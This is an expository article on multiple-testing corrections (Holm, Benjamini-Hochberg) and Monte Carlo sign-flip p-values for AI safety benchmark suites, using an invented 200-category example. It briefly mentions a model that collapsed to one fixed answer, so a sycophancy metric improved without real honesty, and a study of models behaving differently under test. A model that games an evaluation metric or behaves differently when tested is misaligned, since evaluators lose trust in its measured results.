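# Multiple testing with simulated p-values in AI safety evaluation

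## Many safety tests at once: p-values, false alarms and error rates

Multiple testing is the branch of statistics that deals with running many hypothesis tests at once. Each test carries a small risk of a false alarm, and these risks accumulate, so statisticians use corrections that keep an overall error rate below a chosen limit. A correction takes one p-value from each test. A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the data fit badly with the claim being tested. Textbook corrections assume that the p-values are exact, but analysts often have to estimate them by random simulation, and an estimated p-value can fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

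Both difficulties come up when developers test AI models for safety. A developer wants to know whether a new language model is worse than its predecessor on any of a long list of hazards. The developer runs one test per hazard, and simulation is the practical way to get a p-value for many of these tests.

### An example suite

This section uses an invented benchmark suite as its example, with 200 hazard categories and 50 prompts in each. A new model and its predecessor both answer every prompt five times, and a judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) marks each answer safe or unsafe. This gives 10,000 prompts and 100,000 graded answers, with 250 answers from each model in each category.

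Each category has one null hypothesis, which is the claim that a test is designed to refute. Here, the null hypothesis is that the new model is no more unsafe than the old one in that category. Rejecting it means declaring it false and therefore flagging the category as a regression. Statisticians also call a rejection a discovery.

The pass/fail grading is typical of the field. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on proportions of such binary results.

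If the null hypothesis is "no more unsafe", the burden of proof lies on whoever suspects a regression, and failing to reject the null in a category leaves the question open there. A developer who wants positive evidence of safety has to take "worse by at least a specified margin" as the null instead and try to reject it. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

### One category, one test

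A test statistic is a number computed from the data and chosen so that large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. For the suite, a natural choice is the difference in unsafe rates. To compute it, we subtract the old model's number of unsafe answers from the new model's for each prompt, add up the 50 differences, and divide by 250.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as large as the one observed:

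p = P(T ≥ t_obs), computed under the null hypothesis.

*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) defines a p-value as valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the p-value is c or less is at most c, for every c between 0 and 1. This property makes the p-value useful, because when there is nothing to find, it falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. When a null hypothesis covers many situations, the p-value is the largest of the probabilities that those situations give. "No more unsafe" covers models that are equally unsafe, slightly safer or much safer, and the largest probability normally comes from the borderline case of two equally unsafe models.

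A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that on 40 of the 50 prompts both models gave the same number of unsafe answers. On the other ten the counts differed by one, nine times to the new model's disadvantage and once to the old one's. The test statistic is (9 − 1)/250, or 3.2 percentage points. If the two models are interchangeable on every prompt, each of the ten differences was as likely to go one way as the other, and nine or more going against the new model is as probable as nine or more heads in ten tosses of a coin: 11/1024, about 0.011. (Interchangeable on every prompt is a stronger condition than equally unsafe on average.)

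Real differences vary in size, so the calculation has to cover every way of reversing their signs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a one-sided paired sign-flip test of this type, which the researchers had fixed in advance. They compared methods of forecasting a model's behaviour, with one difference per hazard category, and could enumerate all the sign patterns. Fifty prompts allow 2^50 patterns, about a quadrillion, so an analyst of the example suite would estimate the p-value from a random sample of them.

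The significance level, α, is a threshold that the analyst sets beforehand, by convention usually 0.05. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below α. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, or type I error. Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is a false negative, or type II error.

The test above is one-sided because only a rise in unsafe answers counts against the null hypothesis. A two-sided test checks for a change in either direction. Its p-value is commonly calculated by doubling the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, which here changes 0.011 to 0.021. One-sided tests like this one suit a suite meant to catch regressions, but they cannot show an improvement.

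Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. If the true unsafe rate in one category doubles from 4% to 8%, and the 250 answers from each model are independent, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the increase about 60% of the time. Independence is a simplification, but the estimate suggests that even a sample that looks large would miss the doubling about 40% of the time.

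Hemerik remarks that researchers often treat type I errors as the more serious kind, partly because a rejection tends to lead to a publication and a non-rejection doesn't. That ranking is doubtful in safety work, because a missed regression is released with the model, while a false alarm only leads to an investigation.

### Two hundred categories

Suppose the new model is no worse in any category, so that all 200 null hypotheses are true, and the analyst tests each at 5%. The expected number of false alarms is 200 × 0.05 = 10. This assumes p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Counts of unsafe answers are coarse, so the real figure would be a little lower. Even the p-value of 0.011 from the coin-toss calculation is no longer strong evidence, since about two categories in 200 would have one that low by chance.

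If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among m true null hypotheses is 1 − (1 − α)^m. With α = 0.05, this probability exceeds 0.5 at m = 14 and is 0.99996 at m = 200.

Tests within a suite are seldom independent. The expected number of false alarms is ten either way, because expectations add whether or not the tests are related, but dependence can greatly change the chance of at least one false alarm. If all 200 tests were copies of the same test, there would be no false alarms 95% of the time and 200 the other 5%, which still averages ten.

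There are two standard ways to define an error rate for the whole collection of tests. Let V be the number of true null hypotheses the procedure rejects and R the total number of hypotheses it rejects.

- The familywise error rate (FWER) is P(V > 0), the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V / max(R, 1), the average share of true null hypotheses among the rejections. The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when nothing is rejected.

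The FDR is never larger than the FWER, because the share of rejections that are false is at most 1 and is zero whenever V is zero. When every null hypothesis is true, the two rates are equal, because every rejection is then false.

The FWER and the FDR differ when there are real regressions. Suppose 20 of the 200 categories have truly got worse, and each test has the same 60% power as before. Uncorrected testing at 5% would flag about 12 of them, along with about 9 of the 180 unchanged categories. The FWER is close to 1, which is not very informative. About 9 of the 21 flags, or 43%, are false alarms, and this share matters to the team that has to investigate them. An FDR limit of 5% or 10% suits that use. If a single flagged category is enough to block a release, it is more natural to limit the FWER.

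The FDR is an average over hypothetical repetitions, so the list of rejections actually in hand can be much worse than the average. Hemerik similarly warns that a 5% limit on the FWER doesn't mean that, once something has been rejected, there is a 95% probability that all the rejections are correct. For example, if all the null hypotheses are true, every rejection is wrong.

Hemerik defines power across many tests as the expected fraction of false null hypotheses that the procedure rejects, so in a suite with 20 regressions, a power of 60% means catching 12 on average. A crude way to limit false alarms is to use a stricter threshold for every test, but this also reduces power. At a level of 0.05/200 = 0.00025 per category, the expected number of false alarms drops from ten to 0.05, and the power to detect the doubling from 4% to 8% drops from about 60% to about 6%. Holm's procedure, which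 limits the FWER, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the FDR, both use less strict thresholds for some of the tests.

### Where chance enters

Chance enters the suite in four places.

1. **Choice of items:** the 50 prompts in a category stand in for a much larger set that could have represented the same hazard, and another 50 would have given another result.
2. **Sampled answers:** a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next.
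3. **Grading:** the judge is itself a language model and may mark the very same answer safe once and unsafe the next time.
4. **Simulated draws:** an analyst who estimates a p-value by simulation generates a finite number of random values of the test statistic, and a fresh batch would give a slightly different estimate.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the random choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the random sampling of answers. The total variance is the sum of their variances. Taking more answers per question averages out the prediction noise but does not change the data noise. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the data noise in the comparison, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions.

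Wang quantifies this for HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions. At around 50% accuracy, two models tested without pairing must differ by about 11 percentage points for p < 0.05. Pairing the questions or averaging over many answers reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to rates of unsafe answers, which is why the example suite gives both models the same prompts and takes five answers to each.

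It is less clear how much variance the judge adds. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same responses to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the judges' randomness. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), by contrast, resampling the answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rerunning the judges. But that benchmark used an ensemble of judges, which averages out some of their randomness, and had only three response samples per model. In a suite with a single judge, the judge's share of the variance is probably closer to 44.7%, although a safe/unsafe verdict leaves less room for variation than a numerical score.

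Evaluators can also easily miss the judge's randomness. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran each judgment three times and at first found almost perfect consistency, because the software that relayed the requests had returned a stored copy of the earlier reply in 99.8% of the repeats.

An LLM judge can also be consistently biased in one direction, and averaging its scores doesn't remove that bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives.

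### How often papers report any statistics

Most benchmark papers report no statistical tests, so they have no p-values to correct for multiple testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) has the latest count for benchmark papers specifically. It reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo was still citing that figure in September 2026.

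Anand's newer audit covers a different population, 227 papers from 2024 to 2026 that use a language-model judge to compare systems, whether or not they introduce a benchmark. Of these, 45.8% reported uncertainty in some form, even if only a standard deviation, and 19.8% stated whether the evaluation had been repeated. The two definitions differ too much for the gap between 16% and 46% to show progress.

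Yu and colleagues report that safety benchmarks typically publish point estimates without confidence intervals, though they give no matching percentage for safety benchmarks. About 94% of these benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, mostly in a disclaimer. Cost partly explains the missing intervals in benchmarks of AI agents, where each task can take many paid model calls. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld among the influential benchmarks that give point estimates with no formal intervals or significance tests.

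*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of whether models behave differently under test in Indian languages, is one exception. It reports 24 tests on harmful prompts and 24 on benign ones, with a Holm correction within each set. Without a correction, 24 independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. The split into two sets matters because an error rate always refers to a particular family of tests. If two families each have an FWER of 5%, the chance of at least one false rejection across both can be as high as 10%. In the example suite, the family is all 200 categories.

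## Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg and related corrections

A multiple-testing correction takes all the p-values in a family and returns a list of rejections. The corrections in this section sort the p-values from the smallest, p(1), to the largest, p(m), where m is the number of tests. They then compare each p(i) with a threshold τ(i) that depends only on the rank i, m and the chosen error limit α.

### Step-up and step-down rules

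A step-down procedure starts with the smallest p-value. It rejects hypotheses as long as p(i) ≤ τ(i) and stops at the first failure, even if a later p-value is below its own threshold. A step-up procedure starts with the largest p-value and works backwards until it finds a rank k with p(k) ≤ τ(k). It then rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values, including any whose p-values exceed their own thresholds. With the same thresholds, a step-up procedure rejects everything that a step-down procedure does, and sometimes more.

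Hemerik explains that the names "step-down" and "step-up" make sense for test statistics, though they look backwards for p-values. The smallest p-value usually belongs to the largest statistic, so a step-down procedure, which starts with the smallest p-value, moves down through the statistics.

| Procedure | Threshold τ(i) | Direction | Limits | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
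| Bonferroni | α/m | either | FWER | none |
| Holm | α/(m + 1 − i) | step-down | FWER | none |
| Hochberg | α/(m + 1 − i) | step-up | FWER | independence or some forms of positive dependence |
| Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) | iα/m | step-up | FDR | independence or some forms of positive dependence |

Bonferroni's threshold is the same at every rank, so the direction makes no difference. For the example suite it is 0.05/200 = 0.00025, the strict level from the previous section.

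Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, proposed thresholds that start at Bonferroni's and rise with each rejection. He argued that his procedure should replace Bonferroni's for testing, since it rejects everything Bonferroni rejects and needs no further assumption, though it doesn't give narrower confidence intervals. The gain depends on how many null hypotheses are clearly false. In Holm's example of ten tests, four effects are very large, two are moderate and four are zero. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects with probability 0.439 and Holm with probability 0.565. In a suite of 200 categories with 20 regressions, the gain is tiny, because even after 20 correct rejections the threshold rises only from 0.00025 to 0.05/180, or about 0.00028.

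Hochberg (1988), in *A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance*, kept Holm's thresholds but started from the largest p-value instead of the smallest. The change matters when several p-values are moderately small. With two tests, p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 and α = 0.05, Holm compares 0.03 with 0.025 and stops without rejecting either hypothesis, while Hochberg compares 0.04 with 0.05 and rejects both. The extra power depends on Simes's inequality, which states that, when all m null hypotheses are true, the chance that at least one p(i) is at or below iα/m is at most α. Simes proved it for independent p-values and found in simulations that it also held for a variety of correlated ones. It can fail under some forms of dependence, so Hochberg's procedure lacks Holm's unconditional guarantee.

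Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, applied the thresholds from Simes's inequality to the individual hypotheses. BH and Holm have the same threshold at the first and last ranks, but at any rank i in between, BH's is larger by a factor of i(m + 1 − i)/m, where m is the number of hypotheses. At rank 100 of 200, with a significance level of 0.05, BH compares the p-value with 0.025 and Holm with about 0.0005.

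### Ten p-values

Suppose a smaller suite has ten categories, with the sorted p-values below, and the analyst sets α = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm and Hochberg | BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
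| 6 | 0.0295 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni rejects two hypotheses, because only the p-values 0.001 and 0.003 are at or below its threshold of 0.005. Holm rejects the same two, counting them as regressions, and stops at rank 3, where 0.016 exceeds the threshold of 0.0063. Hochberg works down from rank 10, finds no p-value below the threshold for its rank until rank 2, and also rejects these two.

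BH works down from rank 10 as well, but stops at rank 6, where 0.0295 is just below its threshold of 0.030. It therefore rejects six hypotheses, including those at ranks 3, 4 and 5, even though their p-values exceed their own thresholds.

BH chooses a single cut-off for the whole list of p-values. If an analyst tests m hypotheses and rejects every one with a p-value of t or less, the expected number of false rejections is at most mt. Dividing mt by the number of rejections gives a rough, pessimistic estimate of the share that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure makes as many rejections as possible while keeping this estimate at or below α. In the example, a cut-off of 0.0295 gives at most 10 × 0.0295 = 0.295 expected false rejections among six, or 4.9%. Extending the list to the seventh p-value would give 0.6 among seven, or 8.6%. A cut-off at the third p-value gives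 0.16 among three, or 5.3%, which is over the limit, but BH still rejects the third hypothesis because the estimate for the longer list of six is under it.

### Why Holm's procedure limits the FWER

The proof uses Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Suppose m₀ ≥ 1 of the m null hypotheses are true. A valid p-value for a true null hypothesis is at or below α/m₀ with probability at most α/m₀. The probability that at least one of these m₀ p-values is at or below α/m₀ is therefore at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

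It remains to show that Holm makes no false rejection when all m₀ of these p-values are above α/m₀. Take the true null hypothesis with the smallest p-value and call its rank j. Only false null hypotheses come before it, and there are m − m₀ of them, so j is at most m − m₀ + 1. Then m + 1 − j is at least m₀, so the threshold α/(m + 1 − j) is at most α/m₀. The p-value at rank j is above α/m₀, so it is above its threshold. Holm therefore stops at rank j or earlier and rejects no true null hypothesis, so the FWER is at most α.

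Holm needs no assumption about dependence between the tests because Boole's inequality holds for any events, however they are related. Bonferroni's FWER is at most αm₀/m, which leaves part of α unused when some null hypotheses are false. Holm's thresholds rise because each correct rejection removes one false null hypothesis from the count, so α is divided among fewer remaining hypotheses.

### Why BH limits the FDR under independence

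Ruodu Wang's *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof that changes one p-value at a time. Let R be the number of rejections BH makes. For a true null hypothesis k, let R_k be the number it would make if p_k were replaced with 0 and the other p-values stayed the same.

Let R be the number of hypotheses BH rejects, and R_k the number it would reject if p_k were 0. If BH rejects hypothesis k, then R = R_k. This is because R is the largest r for which at least r p-values are at or below rα/m. A rejected p_k is at or below Rα/m, so it already counts towards the total at R and at every larger r, and lowering it to 0 changes none of those totals. The same reasoning works in reverse, so BH rejects exactly r hypotheses, including k, if and only if p_k ≤ rα/m and R_k = r.

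R_k depends only on the other p-values. If p_k is independent of them, the two probabilities multiply:

P(BH rejects k and R = r) = P(p_k ≤ rα/m) × P(R_k = r) ≤ (rα/m) × P(R_k = r).

A false rejection in a list of length r adds 1/r to the false share. Multiplying by 1/r cancels the r on the right and leaves (α/m) × P(R_k = r). The probabilities P(R_k = r) sum to 1 over all r, so hypothesis k contributes at most α/m to the FDR. Adding up the m₀ true null hypotheses gives

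FDR ≤ αm₀/m ≤ α.

The first inequality is an equality if the p-values of the true null hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, if 180 of 200 categories are unchanged and α = 0.05, the FDR is 4.5%. Benjamini and Hochberg pointed out that the p-values of the false null hypotheses may depend on one another in any way if they are independent of the p-values of the true ones.

Independence is a strong assumption for a benchmark suite. The bound still holds under some forms of positive dependence, but *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) shows that it can fail for correlated two-sided tests. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction is valid under any dependence but has less power than Benjamini-Hochberg. The section on dependence between tests covers all three cases.

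### Smaller p-values never remove a rejection

In *A Framework for Monte Carlo based Multiple Testing*, Gandy and Hahn (2014) call a procedure monotonic if lowering p-values or raising α can add rejections but never remove them. Bonferroni, Holm, Hochberg and BH are all monotonic because their thresholds never fall as the p-value's rank rises.

To see this, suppose a procedure rejects k hypotheses and we then lower some of the p-values. No entry in the sorted list goes up, so every rank that met its threshold still meets it, and the procedure now rejects k′ ≥ k hypotheses. Each hypothesis rejected before still has a p-value of at most τ(k), and it is still rejected even if others now rank ahead of it. If it ranked beyond k′, the p-value at rank k′ + 1 would be at most τ(k), and therefore at most τ(k′ + 1), so the procedure would have rejected more than k′ hypotheses.

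The four procedures share a related property, which Gandy and Hahn also use. Lowering the p-values of rejected hypotheses, or raising those of the others, does not change which hypotheses are rejected.

Monotonicity means that stronger evidence of a regression in one safety category can never remove the flag from another. With BH, however, stronger evidence in one category can help to flag another. In the ten-value example, raising the sixth-smallest p-value from 0.0295 to 0.0301 reduces the number of rejections from six to two, although the p-values at ranks 3, 4 and 5 have not changed. Many simulations have an error well above 0.0006, and a later section examines this error for the same ten p-values.

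### Choosing between the FWER and the FDR

Benjamini and Hochberg argued that the FWER matters when a single false rejection is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. They recommended the FDR for screening, where researchers want many leads but too many false ones would burden the follow-up. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) similarly recommends Holm for confirmatory claims and BH for screening and discovery. In safety work, the choice depends on what a rejection means, which differs between a search for regressions and a certification.

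In a search for regressions, missing a real regression is worse than a false rejection, which only raises a false alarm. Neither the FWER nor the FDR limits missed regressions, but BH usually misses fewer of them. This favours BH, perhaps with an FDR limit of 10% instead of 5%.

BH's advantage over Bonferroni depends on the size of the regressions. Suppose 20 of the 200 categories have got worse, and that the tests and answers are independent. If the unsafe rate doubles from 4% to 8% in each of the 20, Bonferroni finds about 6% of the regressions and BH at the 5% level finds about 10%. If the rate triples to 12%, Bonferroni finds about 43% and BH about 74%. BH helps most when several effects are clear enough to raise its cut-off. It helps little when a suite has too few answers per category.

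BH gains this power by allowing more false alarms. If all 20 regressions were so large that their p-values were practically zero, BH would compare the next smallest p-value with 21 × 0.00025 = 0.00525. The chance that at least one of the 180 unchanged categories has a p-value that low is 61%, so the FWER is at least 61%, while the FDR is 4.5%. A policy that blocks a release whenever any category is flagged needs Holm, unless a second test on fresh data confirms each flag.

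Certification relies on non-inferiority tests, in which a false rejection declares an unsafe category safe. If a developer publishes a list of 150 safe categories at an FDR of 5%, a typical list could contain seven or eight unsafe ones, which few users of a certificate would accept. Holm is the better default for certification because it keeps the probability that the list contains even one unsafe category at or below 5%.

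No correction is needed if the developer certifies the model only when all 200 categories pass. Each test can then use the full 5% level, because a false certificate requires an unsafe category to pass, and any given unsafe category passes with probability at most 5%. This rule is hard to satisfy, though. Even a model that is safe in every category would pass all 200 tests only about 13% of the time if the tests were independent and each had 99% power.

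### What an FDR bound says about one list

Controlling the FDR limits only the average share of rejections that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg explained why no procedure can limit this share in every list of rejections. When all the null hypotheses are true, any rejection is false, so a procedure that always kept this share below 5% could never reject anything.

Bounding the FDR, which is an average, also limits how often bad lists occur. Hemerik gives as an exercise the proof that if a procedure has an FDR of at most α, the false share of its rejections is γ or more with probability at most α/γ. For α = 0.05, this means that half or more of the rejections are false in at most 10% of repetitions. Many readers would take "FDR below 5%" to guarantee much more than that, although actual lists are often better than this worst case.

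A single entry on the list has even less protection. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments, in which the p-value for mortality was 0.0095, the fourth smallest. The Bonferroni correction and Hochberg's procedure each rejected only the three hypotheses with the smallest p-values. BH also rejected the fourth, because 0.0095 is below its threshold of 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133. They concluded that the claim of lower mortality now had adequate support, but their bound does not justify this, because it applies to the list of four as a whole. A reader who cares only about mortality is relying on the weakest of the four results, since the other three had p-values of 0.0019 or less.

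Gandy and Hahn note that an FWER guarantee still holds for a subset of the rejections, but an FDR guarantee generally does not. Suppose BH flags 19 real regressions and one false alarm, and the team responsible for medical advice looks only at its own category, which contains only the false alarm. All of the flags that team sees are false, even though only 5% of the full list is. With Holm, the probability that any team receives a false alarm is at most 5%.

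### What counts as one family

Changing the family of tests can change the result even when the data stay the same. If the analyst adds ten categories with large p-values to the ten in the example, the BH thresholds halve, and BH rejects two hypotheses instead of six. Holm rejects one instead of two.

Adding obvious regressions, by contrast, makes BH more likely to reject the other hypotheses. If the smallest p-value among ten categories is 0.04 and the others are much larger, BH rejects nothing. If we then add 90 categories with known regressions and p-values near zero, the 0.04 moves to rank 91 of 100, where the threshold is 0.0455, and BH rejects that hypothesis too. Holm still doesn't reject it, because after 90 rejections it compares 0.04 with 0.05/10 = 0.005, the same threshold as before. An analyst who can choose the family after seeing the p-values can therefore influence the outcome,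 and with BH can do so in either direction.

Three papers from 2026 define the family of tests differently. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), a study of training models not to change their answers to suit the user, uses the widest family. The researchers pooled all 166 tests in the paper, across several experiments, and applied BH at 5%. It rejected 77 null hypotheses, with p-values up to 0.0228 against a threshold of 77 × 0.05/166 = 0.0232. They used one family because, they argued, the FDR is a property of the whole set of comparisons a paper reports. They also pointed out that the FDR bound does not identify which of the 77 rejections are false.

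Pooling protects a reader who counts successes across the whole paper, but it cannot correct for a misleading measurement. One of the significant reductions in sycophancy came from a model that had collapsed to giving the same answer whatever the user said. Its answers did change less often, so rejecting the null hypothesis may well be statistically correct, but the model had not become more honest. Mytsyk and colleagues mark this case in their results. All 166 tests were also one-sided and could detect only improvement, so none could have flagged the increase of 11 percentage points in the rate of changed answers under one alternative training method.

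In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They used 100 "ladders", each made up of seven versions of a statement, ordered from least to most desirable. For each ladder, the null hypothesis was that position on the ladder did not help predict the model's choices. They estimated the p-values from 200 random permutations and applied BH at 5%, treating each model's 100 ladders as a separate family.

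Correcting each model's p-values as a separate family suits a claim about one model at a time, but the 5% limit then applies to each model's list and not to the combined results. Across the study's 16 model configurations, the chance of at least one false rejection would have been 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%, if all the null hypotheses had been true and the tests independent. The choice hardly mattered here. About 95.1% of ladders passed overall, which would put the cut-off for a single pooled family near 0.048. In the two configurations for which Ajayi and colleagues discuss separate results, 85% and 99% passed, giving cut-offs of about 0.043 and 0.050. Separate families matter more when one model has many real effects and another has few, because pooling lets the first model's strong results relax the threshold for the second.

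On a leaderboard, the family of tests depends on which comparisons readers are meant to make. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, declared two families before looking at the p-values. One compares only neighbours in the ranking, which gives K − 1 tests for K models, and the other compares all pairs, which gives K(K − 1)/2. For ten models, these are 9 and 45 tests.

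Kotawala calls a comparison unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Among 40 comparisons on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, 11 were unresolved without correction and 14 with a Bonferroni or Holm correction. All gaps above five percentage points that were significant without correction remained significant with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

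Whether the correction covers only neighbouring pairs or all pairs can decide a close case. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten were unresolved after correction for nine tests. The models ranked fifth and sixth were resolved, because separating them takes 5,786 questions without correction and roughly 9,600 with a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. Kotawala estimates that correcting for all 45 pairs multiplies the uncorrected requirement by about 2.14, which raises it to about 12,400 questions. The benchmark is therefore large enough to separate these two models if the leaderboard is meant only to order neighbours, but slightly too small if it is meant for comparing every pair.

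## The ideal p-value and its Monte Carlo estimate

Holm, BH and the other corrections take p-values as inputs. For the example suite, the paired sign-flip test mentioned earlier can produce them. It works directly on the recorded grades and needs no formula for how unsafe answers are distributed.

### A sign-flip test for one category

Suppose a category has 50 prompts, and the two models gave the same number of unsafe answers on each of 40 of them. On the other ten, the new model gave three more unsafe answers on one prompt, two more on each of two prompts, one more on each of five prompts, and one fewer on each of two prompts.

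1. Average the 50 differences in unsafe share. The new model gave ten more unsafe answers out of 250, so the observed statistic T is 0.04, or 4 percentage points.
2. Toss a fair coin for each prompt and reverse the sign of its difference on heads. This has the same effect as swapping the two models' grades on that prompt.
3. Recompute the mean. The result is one draw, T*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B draws, and count the exceedances S, which are the draws with T* ≥ T.

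The Monte Carlo p-value is (1 + S)/(1 + B). With 999 draws and 30 exceedances, it is 31/1000 = 0.031.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses a two-sided version with 100,000 random sets of signs and counts the draws whose absolute mean is at least the observed absolute mean. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) uses a one-sided version and gives a good reason for comparing signs. Two runs of the same model with the same random seeds begin alike and then diverge, so a single changed answer is no evidence that an edit to the model had an effect. But if the edit had no effect, a change is equally likely to go in either direction.

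### The exact null hypothesis

The null hypothesis of the sign-flip test is that the two models are interchangeable on every prompt, meaning that swapping their grades on any set of prompts leaves the probability of the whole data set unchanged. This hypothesis is narrower than "the new model's average unsafe rate is no higher". Related prompts break the condition, and a later section covers tests that flip their signs together.

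*Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same gap in randomised experiments. Critics have long dismissed the "sharp" null hypothesis, that a treatment has exactly zero effect on everyone, as implausible and uninteresting. The paper shows that many one-sided tests of the sharp null are also valid for a "bounded" null, under which the effects may vary but none is positive. In the suite, the bounded null allows the new model to be safer on some prompts, by any amount, but not less safe on any.

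Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2026) prove a result in *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* that applies more directly to the suite because their test randomly swaps values within independent pairs. Making the new model's grades safer on any prompt can only raise the p-value. False alarms are therefore most likely when the models are interchangeable, so a test valid in that case is valid throughout the bounded null hypothesis.

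The guarantee does not cover the hypothesis that the new model's average number of unsafe answers is no higher. Suppose the new model gives five fewer unsafe answers on 2% of all possible prompts, one more on 10%, and equally many on the rest, so that the averages are equal. A random sample of 50 prompts has a 36% chance of including none of that 2%. Every nonzero difference then counts against the new model, and five of them are enough for a p-value of 1/32. Overall, the test rejects at the 5% level about 21% of the time.

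This error shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Caughey and colleagues mention dividing the statistic by its standard error, a common remedy for permutation tests, but this does not help with sign flips of a mean. Reversing signs leaves the squared differences unchanged, so the draws keep the same order. With 50 prompts, it is safer to read a rejection as evidence that the new model is worse on at least some prompts in the category, which is usually reason enough to investigate.

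### The ideal p-value

Gandy and Hahn (2012), in *MMCTest*, call the p-value that an analyst could get by running through all permutations the ideal p-value. For the sign-flip test it is

p∞ = P(T* ≥ T, given the recorded data),

where only the coin tosses are random. It is ideal only in being free of simulation error. Another 50 prompts, or another run of the judge, would give another ideal p-value.

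In the example, reversing the sign of a zero difference changes nothing, so only ten signs matter and there are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely patterns. The ten differences add up to 14 answers if all are positive. A pattern's total is at least the observed 10 if the differences it makes negative add up to at most two answers. One pattern has no negative differences, seven have negative differences adding up to one answer, and 23 have negative differences adding up to two. The ideal p-value is therefore 31/1024, or 0.0303.

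Once the data are fixed, T is a constant, and each draw uses fresh coin tosses. The exceedances are therefore independent, each with probability p∞, and S has a binomial distribution. The fraction S/B equals p∞ on average, with a standard error of √(p∞(1 − p∞)/B). For 999 draws and p∞ = 0.0303, the standard error is 0.0054, so most estimates fall between 0.02 and 0.04.

### Why the estimate adds one

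S/B is right on average, but it is not a valid p-value. Adding one to the top and bottom introduces a bias but gives (1 + S)/(1 + B), which is valid for any number of draws.

To prove this, we treat the observed statistic as draw 0, with no signs reversed, so T₀ = T and the simulated values are T₁ to T_B. Under the null hypothesis, random sign reversals don't change the distribution of the data, so we can apply one extra random set of reversals to the data at the start without altering any probability. Draw 0 then uses only the extra set, and every other draw uses the extra set combined with its own. Multiplying any sign by an independent, fair random sign gives a fair random sign, so all 1 + B sets of signs are random and independent of one another. Given the sizes of the differences, T₀ to T_B are therefore exchangeable, so T₀ is no more likely than any other to be among the largest.

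The number 1 + S counts how many of these values are at or above T₀, including T₀ itself. At most k of the 1 + B values can have k or fewer values at or above them. Hence

P(1 + S ≤ k) ≤ k/(1 + B).

Setting k to the largest whole number not above c(1 + B) gives P((1 + S)/(1 + B) ≤ c) ≤ c, which is the definition of validity.

If no two values tie, the probability is exactly k/(1 + B), as *Residual Model Criticism for Fitted SDE Implementations* (2026) states for draws from a simulated model. Ties, which are common in counts of unsafe answers, make the test more conservative. The proof also requires the analyst to choose B in advance, so stopping as soon as the estimate looks small would invalidate the proof. The section on early stopping describes sequential p-values that allow the analyst to stop early.

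Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, point out that the step of combining reversals requires the allowed patterns to form a group, so that combining any two gives another allowed pattern. The full set of 2^50 sign patterns forms a group. An analyst who tried to balance the draws by always flipping exactly 25 of the 50 signs would lose the guarantee, because combining two such patterns may not give a pattern that flips 25.

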